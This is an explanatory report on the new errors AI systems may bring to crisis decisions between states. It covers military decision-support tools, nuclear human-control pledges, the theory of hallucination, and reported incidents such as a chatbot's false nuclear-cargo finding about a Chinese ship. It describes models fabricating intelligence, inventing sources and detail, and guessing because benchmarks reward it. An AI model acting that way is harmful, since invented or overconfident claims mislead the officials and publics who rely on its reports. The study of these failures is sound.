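# New errors that AI systems could bring to crisis decisions between states

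## Miscalculation in a crisis and what an AI delegate does

Governments in a crisis sometimes start or widen a war that they would have avoided if they had understood the facts better. Historians and political scientists attribute such mistakes mainly to leaders' fear, anger, overconfidence or lack of good information. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence work, planning and targeting. Because software feels no fear, it may prevent some of these mistakes, but it may also introduce others that people seldom make.

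The database *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) provides a widely used definition of a crisis. A state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of fighting. Because the definition depends on what decision-makers perceive, a crisis can begin with a false belief. The time limit helps explain why armed forces want faster analysis.

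A miscalculation in a crisis is a choice based on a false belief about the facts, the rival's intentions or strength, or the results of acting. In April 1982 Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, expecting Britain to protest but not fight. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by mid-June, and about 900 people died. The junta had misjudged how much the islands mattered to the British government, and satellite photographs could not have corrected that mistake.

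Some writers use "miscalculation" more narrowly. The William J. Perry Project uses *nuclear miscalculation* to mean a nuclear launch by a state that falsely believes an attack is imminent, a risk that grows as the time between detection and response shrinks. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish between escalation that a state intends, escalation that it does not foresee (usually because it crossed a line the rival cared about), and escalation that follows a mistaken or unauthorised act. Miscalculation can contribute to any of them. For example, Argentina intended to invade the Falklands but did not foresee the war that followed.

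### The steps of a crisis decision

A government in a crisis collects information, interprets it, predicts what the rival will do, chooses a response, signals its intentions and acts, usually repeating these steps many times. An AI delegate is an AI system that assesses, recommends, communicates or acts for a state in a crisis, with any degree of human approval. In principle, it can take a person's place at every step.

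Machines already do the most in intelligence collection. The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, runs on a Palantir platform and merges many streams of intelligence on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed the system from 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box.

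Maven has also begun to help with interpretation. It includes large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text on request. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told the author Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns across thousands of detections. As for prediction, *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors who worked with US special forces have tested machine-learning systems that forecast an enemy's attacks.

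In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which people choose among options that software has produced. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. One analyst picks a target and requests ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already on station, and the system offers one with a bigger blast and a revised estimate of harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target escapes.

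Signalling is the use of AI with the least public evidence, though a language model can certainly draft a warning to a rival government. The closest thing in published US plans is Project Grant. The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls its defence department, describes the project in one line, saying it is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

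Self-defence is the easiest case in which to imagine an AI system acting without human involvement. Erskine and Miller give the examples of underwater or aerial vehicles reacting to one another and automatic responses to a cyberattack, either of which could start a war before any leader had decided to fight one. SIPRI also points to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

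When an AI system makes a mistake at an early step, all the later steps build on it, and the people at the end may not know that a machine made it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, raises this concern about nuclear weapons. US doctrine divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Shanahan argues that AI would still have an influence if it were kept out of all five, because ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems inform the same leaders, and a summary that a language model wrote for another purpose can end up in a nuclear assessment without being labeled as AI-written.

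### From decision support to delegated action

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments or options but does not act itself. At the other extreme, a system chooses a course of action and carries it out. Military writers classify systems by where the person stands relative to the decision "loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A person is on the loop if the machine goes ahead unless that person steps in to stop it. In a fully automated system, nobody has the power to authorise the target or stop the machine.

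These terms describe who gives the order, but not how much of the thinking was done before it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems influence this earlier stage, where the system "structure[s] the decision space before the human enters it". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. CSIS takes a more favourable view, that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment. Its strongest evidence is an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is a large saving in labour, but it does not show how often the smaller team misidentified what it was looking at.

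### Where states stand in late 2026

The United States has published more than any other state about its military use of AI, and it is moving fast. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects to lead this effort. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The department also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails. It stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what the people responsible for it intend.

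The Department of War has since launched the Agent Network project and promises to test it rigorously throughout development and fielding. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. They say the network does not select or strike targets on its own.

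The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who put the total number of targets struck at 13,000 in 38 days. They also put the number of Maven users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed in March that AI tools were sifting the data and insisted that humans always make the final decision on a target.

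More delegation to AI may follow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon had given its planners deadlines.

Other states disclose much less. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) had to piece together much of the Chinese and Indian record from technical journals, media and industry reports. These sources point to AI in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Chinese experts disagree about the effect. Some argued in a 2018 Tsinghua University report that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information, while others warn of escalation and nuclear misuse. India's official releases focus on uncrewed systems for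 borders and conventional warfare and avoid discussing nuclear uses.

Nuclear use is the one area where states have something like a common position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association has collected these statements, and their wording varies a good deal.

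| State | Occasion | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) review, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | AI strategy, June 2022; joint NPT paper, August 2022 | Nuclear weapons politically "at all times"; all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use |
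| France | Joint NPT paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT review | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); "all relevant weapons systems" (2025) |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
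| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations on military AI | Decisions on nuclear use; supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

A leader who believes a machine's assessment and gives the order has kept a pledge that covers only the decision. The American, British and French wording also covers "informing" the decision, which includes intelligence and advice, but no agreed definition fixes how much machine analysis it permits, and the major nuclear powers have no active talks on enforcement. On 1 December 2025 (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*), the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which asks states to publish national policies that put human control of AI in nuclear command into practice. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, reports that the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.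 The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures, but thought indirect influence "all but certain". Saalman's survey five months later casts some doubt on the first point, because it lists diagnostics for US nuclear communications among the areas where AI may already be in use, although checking equipment is very different from advising a president.

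There is little evidence on AI delegates at the top of government. Erskine and Miller regard the arrival of such delegates in decisions to go to war as imminent, but call that expectation speculative. Researchers mostly have to examine either decision support, much of it for targeting in wars already under way, or the behaviour of models in simulated crises. Decision support is used in real wars, but it is secret and its users seldom publish their errors. Anyone can study the simulations, though no lives are at stake in them.

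### Kinds of error

A warning system can raise a false alarm by classifying a harmless event as a threat, or it can miss a real threat. In a crisis, a false alarm can lead to a needless attack, and a miss can lead to a surprise defeat. For a given quality of evidence, making the system more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. When real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system rarely misjudges an event. Suppose that one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real attack, and that a system catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Among 1,000 events, it will raise about eleven alarms, of which about ten will be false.

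Bias is error that leans one way on average, and noise is scatter among judgments of the same case. If a rival has 100 missiles ready and a system reports 120 every time, the system has a bias of 20 and no noise. If it reports 80, then 120, then 100, it has noise and no bias. Both do damage, and statisticians add them up:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Noise here means the standard deviation of the answers. Anyone can measure it by repeating a question, but measuring bias requires the right answer, which is seldom known in time during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues measured noise in eight leading models by asking each question five times with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions about nuclear escalation. Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. The scenarios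 have no correct answers, so it is impossible to tell whether either figure shows a bias.

Error correlation measures how strongly two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). It decides what a second opinion is worth. If two judges each err in a share *p* of cases, and any errors they share point the same way, then with error correlation *ρ* both are wrong together in a share

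$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The two judges may be a model and the officer who checks it, or the advisers of two rival governments. If each fails with probability *p* = 10% and their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. This rises to 5.5% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second judge adds no protection.

### Human biases and the test for a new error

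People bring well-known biases to crisis decisions. Overconfident leaders overrate their own forces and plans. When both sides do so, the result can be mutual optimism, in which each side rates its own chances in a war higher than its rival does. Confirmation bias leads people to give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already believe. Leaders tend to attribute a rival's hostile moves to its character and their own to circumstances, and they assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious to other states. Loss aversion makes them take larger risks to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain. In groupthink, advisers in a close-knit group keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Fear, anger and exhaustion narrow the options people consider. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, is also a human failing, but it arises only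 when people use machines.

An error by an AI delegate counts as new if people seldom make it, or if they make it in a different pattern or on a different scale. A model may cite a document that never existed, which intelligence officers rarely do in good faith. Officers do misread radar tracks, but a thousand officers with different training are unlikely to misread the same track in the same way at the same time, as a thousand copies of one model might. Software can also apply a bad targeting rule to every target on the map within hours, while a human planner using that rule could do only limited harm in a day. A model that mistakes a large military exercise for the start of an invasion has made an old error, unless it was misled by something that would never have misled a person.

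## Fabricated and misread intelligence

A fabrication, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a claim that a model presents as fact but no source supports. In intelligence work, this can happen in three ways. A model may invent a fact, such as a meeting or a document that never existed. It may misread a real source, for instance by turning one injured soldier into several. Or it may combine accurate sources into a conclusion that none of them supports. For example, a model could report that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts because the ship's cargo list includes high-strength steel and a news article mentions that centrifuges for enriching uranium contain such steel.

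Each failure needs a different check. An analyst who looks for an invented document will soon find that it does not exist. To catch a misreading, the analyst has to read the cited passage. A bad inference is harder to catch, because every citation can be genuine and every quotation accurate. Only someone who knows the subject will point out that the same steel is also used in aircraft and golf clubs.

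Tests of models have found both of the subtler failures. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misreading, in which a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of quiz questions for testing models. The model got the authors and year right but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) reports a bad inference from a test on hospital records. A database query had cut some medication lists short, and models added the drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. A military analyst would make the same mistake by reporting a missile at a base only because units of that type usually have one.

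### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it processes a vast body of text and learns to assign a probability to any passage. In post-training, developers adjust this base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces fabrications and that post-training leaves many of them in place because developers grade models in a way that favours guessing.

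The first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is the birthday of its lead author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Millions of sentences consist of a name, the words "was born on" and a date, so a model learns that pattern very well. But the pattern does not show which date belongs to which person. To learn that, the model needs text about the person, and there may be little or none. It then writes a well-formed sentence with a more or less random date, and nothing in the wording shows that the date is a guess.

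Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Picture a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To score a model on it, testers count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and err the share of its own output that is false. For any base model,

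$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

A base model generates falsehoods at least twice as often as it misjudges statements, minus two corrections. The first is |V|/|E|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so this correction is about half a percentage point. If these numbers vary between questions, the bound uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|. The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

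The factor of 2 comes from the two halves of the test. If a model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes output the falsehood. If it rejects a true statement, the probability missing from that statement has gone elsewhere, mostly to falsehoods. Either mistake adds its full weight to err but only half its weight to the test score, because it affects only half of the test.

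A related bound covers facts that follow no pattern. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

With ten billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a base model will give a wrong birthday at least 19.3% minus δ of the time. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, presented an earlier, simpler version without questions or "I don't know" answers.

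Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it. Facts that matter in a crisis, such as a brigade's position this morning, are not in the training text, so a model can get them right only by reading them in a document supplied with the question. Models can also misread the text they are given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, instead of 1. They attribute this error to a weak model rather than a rare fact. Models process text in chunks of several letters, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

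Some researchers regard fabrication as inevitable. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because the minimum error rate they derive applies only to base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never fabricate. Post-training could move models toward this behavior, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing raises the expected score, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will pick one that guesses.

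Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A government that wanted 99% confidence before it heard that a ship was carrying nuclear parts would make a mistake cost 99.

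### The Chinese ship incident of spring 2026

The best-known case of an AI error in a confrontation between major powers comes from the US war with Iran. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the result.

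The armed forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had written it with AI, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They called off the boarding. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

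The account rests on four anonymous sources, and not all of them vouched for every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's wording, in which two sources described the boarding party, and one of those two and a third person described the aircraft. Ynet's retelling misreads this and credits all four with both details. A single source supplied the most quoted remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond.

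CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the size of the error is unclear. The cargo may have been grain, or it may have been industrial machinery with possible nuclear uses, which a cautious human analyst would also have flagged. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, although a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.

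CNN's sources also did not explain how the model went wrong. It may have invented a description for an item listed only by code, misread a line of the manifest, or linked a harmless item to an intercepted message about something else. Any of these would fit the statement that it "inaccurately identified the material". The incident is fairly good evidence that an AI-assisted error can go uncaught until aircraft are in the air, but poor evidence about which kind of error AI systems bring to a crisis.

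### A football match that never took place

A British police case is much better documented, although no state was threatening another. The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October a safety advisory group, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, advised Villa not to give tickets to Maccabi's fans. After a public outcry, the group asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing. The police report, dated 24 October, described a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but the two clubs played no such match.

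The official confirmation comes from Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. His letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), reports that one police interviewee traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report. He had blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*, before he told MPs in January that the error came from Copilot. The home secretary then said she had lost confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*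 (2026).

Cooke's dates make it doubtful that the invented match was a reason for the ban, though news coverage often presented it as one. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, for example, puts the AI error "behind" the decision. The match was in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group gave its advice, and the police briefing of 16 October did not contain the new errors in the later report. However, Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they chose to recommend a ban, so the match may have had some influence. Either way, the written report mattered because the group meant to use it to reconsider the question.

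Cooke lists seven other false or exaggerated statements in the same report and does not trace any of them to AI. The police wrote that the Dutch force had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The Dutch put the number at 1,200 and told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris. The police also merged several sources to claim that over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military. They wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, when someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke attributes the report's slant to confirmation bias.

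The document contained both a football match invented by an AI system and misreadings and bad inferences that may well have come from people. The seven other errors all distorted something real, and nearly all of them made the Israeli fans look more dangerous. The sentence about the invented match mentioned no violence, and it would have been the easiest error to catch, since anyone could have looked up the fixture list. But some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in writing the report.

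### How often models fabricate when they work from documents

Analysts usually give a model files to work from rather than ask it to answer from memory. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often models invent answers in that situation. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so the correct answer to every question was known. Some questions asked about people or things that the documents never mentioned, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was invented.

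Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The documents were about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short book. The best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Most of the other leading models invented answers to 5% to 7%, and the median model to about 25%. If errors are independent, an analyst who asks ten such questions has an 11% chance of getting at least one invented answer from the best model and a 94% chance from the median one.

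The models invented answers more often when the files were longer. Eleven models were also tested on 200,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers to more than 10% of the trap questions. GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 70%, while another model that also started at 7% rose to just over 10%. A crisis file keeps growing as reports come in, so a system that passed its tests on short files could become unreliable when its users most depend on it.

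Finding facts and not inventing them turned out to be separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions, which had no answer. A defence ministry that tested it only on questions with answers would have judged it fairly good. Turning off the randomness in a model's output, a common precaution, does not reliably help either. In 53% of the combinations that Roig tried, models invented less with some randomness left on.

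These models were available around the end of 2025, and the strongest commercial systems may do better. How much better depends heavily on the task, so a government buying a system cannot look up a single rate of fabrication. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, where models drew conclusions from structured data, most never went beyond the data, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in about 4% of its findings. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against an artificial world whose true state the testers know. In its hardest cases, GPT-5.5 made false statements 17% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 18% of the time, but the test's designers chose those cases because several models did badly on them.

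Progress has been uneven too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. The best of five recent models did so in 3.63% of its mentions, about the same rate as the best model of 2024. But Fan and colleagues found a clear improvement from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next, on harder questions.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model fabricates. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that questions with a false premise led every model to fabricate. An analyst who asks which nuclear components a ship is carrying assumes that it is carrying some. CNN's account does not include the wording of the query about the Chinese ship, so it is impossible to tell whether the wording played a part.

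### What source checks, citation and abstention achieve

Fan and colleagues tested whether citations solve the problem. They asked models difficult questions in law, medicine, research and programming, and required a source for every factual claim except in programming. An automated judge looked up each source and compared it with the claim. For the research questions, they recorded separately how often the source was missing or wrong and how often it failed to support the claim.

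| Model and setting | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented sources but far fewer of the unsupported claims. One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Connecting a model to real documents, including those in classified databases, makes it cite them but does not ensure that it reports their contents correctly. The chatbot in the ship incident had such a connection and still got the cargo wrong.

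Someone therefore has to read the sources, which is slow. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims from ten of the models' answers, or around five minutes a claim. At that speed, an intelligence report with 40 claims would take more than three hours to check. The students still disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim. The automated judge was much faster, and its judgments differed from their consensus in 12% of cases. It is also a language model, so it could miss the same things as the model it checks.

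Checking also requires trained staff and agreed rules. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Shanahan, who has warned about AI's indirect influence on nuclear decisions, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a military career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him in its account of strike planning in which the US military missed a note identifying one target as a school. It does not establish that software caused the mistake.

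An easier check is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so any user who compared them would have seen that at least two were wrong. But repetition reveals only errors that vary between answers, so it will not catch a model that misreads the same line the same way every time.

Fabrications also tend to persist within a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. An analyst who doubts an answer should start a new conversation instead of asking the model to confirm it.

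The other approach is to have the model abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is thin. Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained on questions about fictitious paintings and research papers, and much less often on questions about real but obscure ones. They suspect that an obscure item leaves just enough traces in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. A real ship's manifest is obscure rather than fictitious, so a model asked about it is less likely to abstain.

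Abstention also has drawbacks. In the study of software packages, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of requests. Its fabrication rate was the lowest of the five models when measured per response, but the highest when measured per package named. The refusals reduced the number of answers without making the remaining ones more accurate. Officers who get no answer about a third of the time, with a deadline approaching, may try another chatbot.

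A model can also answer but warn that it may be wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests. The three that fabricated least expressed some doubt in 29% of their fabrications, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Even those three gave no warning in most of their fabrications, and a warning helps only if it reaches the person making the decision. In the ship incident, any doubt in the chatbot's first answer could have been lost when AI was used again to turn the findings into a standard report.

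### Comparison with human intelligence failures

States have gone to war over false intelligence in which AI played no part. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, reported a torpedo attack. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, but none were there this time. Sonar operators had mistaken other noises for torpedoes, and the commander at the scene soon warned that freak weather and overeager operators might explain many of the reports. Analysts at the National Security Agency still linked intercepted messages about other events to the supposed battle. President Johnson ordered air strikes the same day, and within a week Congress authorised a wider war.

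The ship incident has a human precedent too. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with China's consent, and found no such ingredients. The dispute was bitter but ended without violence. This is a reason to be a little sceptical of the claim that the 2026 report "almost started a war", although boarding a ship by force would have been much more dangerous than an agreed inspection.

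Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighter jets over the Red Sea for incoming missiles and fired at them, hitting one. Soon afterwards a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators listed "expectation and false belief" among the causes, because the crew thought that the systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working.

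People have long misread intelligence and drawn bad inferences from it, and AI systems are starting to make the same errors. It is less obvious whether fabricated intelligence is new. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was fabricated. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball had made up a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and someone had forged documents about uranium from Niger.

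In both cases, someone outside the agencies invented the information. Curveball wanted asylum in Germany, and the forger presumably also had something to gain. Intelligence services have long experience with such people, and they ask how a source could know something and why the source is passing it on. Some officials doubted Curveball, but others ignored them. When a chatbot invents a fact, there is no informant to question and no motive to uncover. The falsehood originates in the analyst's own research, where an invented source would once have meant that the analyst was lying. Now an honest analyst's own tools can invent facts, which is a new error by the test of whether people often make the same one.

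A person who quotes a manual or gives an exact version number has usually looked it up, so readers have relied on such detail as a sign of a real source. The fabrications in *Refusing the Impossible* included version numbers, troubleshooting tables and quotations from vendors' manuals, all of them invented. Because a model can invent such detail easily, it is no longer a sign that anyone has seen the original.

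Models do have one advantage over people, in that they can be tested extensively before anyone uses them for real work. Roig could put thousands of trap questions to a model, but nobody could have tested Curveball, or the analysts who believed him, this way. A government that ran such tests with its own files would at least learn how often its system invents things, and how long a file can get before the system does so more often.

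The Iraq case also shows how a false report can affect later assessments. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee criticised analysts for "layering", or building new assessments on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts. AI systems that search government databases could do this much faster. If an analyst files a report containing an invented fact, another analyst's chatbot may retrieve it the next day as a genuine government document. The second chatbot would then be quoting a real source accurately, so a check of its citations would find nothing wrong.

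## Failure outside training conditions

An AI system can do well in every test before a crisis and then fail in the crisis itself. As a small example, GLM 4.6 invented answers much more often when Roig gave it longer files, although the model had not changed. A model's training conditions are the range of situations covered by the data and tasks it learned from. Outside that range, its past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform.

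### What a test score leaves out

A test score is an average over the cases that happen to be in the test. If a share *s* of those cases are unlike anything in the training data, then

$$\text{error rate} = (1-s)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + s\,e_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Suppose that a system is wrong on 1% of familiar cases and half of unfamiliar ones. If one test case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, its error rate on the test is 1.05%. A second system that is equally accurate on familiar cases but never wrong on unfamiliar ones would have an error rate of 1.00%, so the two systems are hard to tell apart by testing. In a crisis where six cases in ten are unfamiliar, the first system would be wrong 30% of the time and the second 0.4%.

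Models fail on unfamiliar cases partly because they learn any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns that hold only in the training data. If most of the missile launchers in a set of satellite photographs stand on concrete pads, a model may learn to look for concrete. It will do well on new photographs of the same bases, but in a crisis the crews may drive the launchers into a forest, where the model will miss them.

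A drop in confidence would at least warn the users, but confidence may not drop. Many classifiers add up the evidence into a score *z* and convert it into a probability:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a classifier has learned from peacetime traffic that longer military convoys make an attack more likely. It calculates its confidence in an attack as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*n* − 30)/10 for a convoy of *n* vehicles, which gives 50% at 30 vehicles and 88% at 50. No convoy in its training data had more than 60. Then the army evacuates a city with 200 trucks and buses, *z* rises to 17, and the confidence exceeds 99.9999%. The formula measures how far a case lies from the dividing line between "attack" and "no attack", but it doesn't account for how closely the case resembles the training data.

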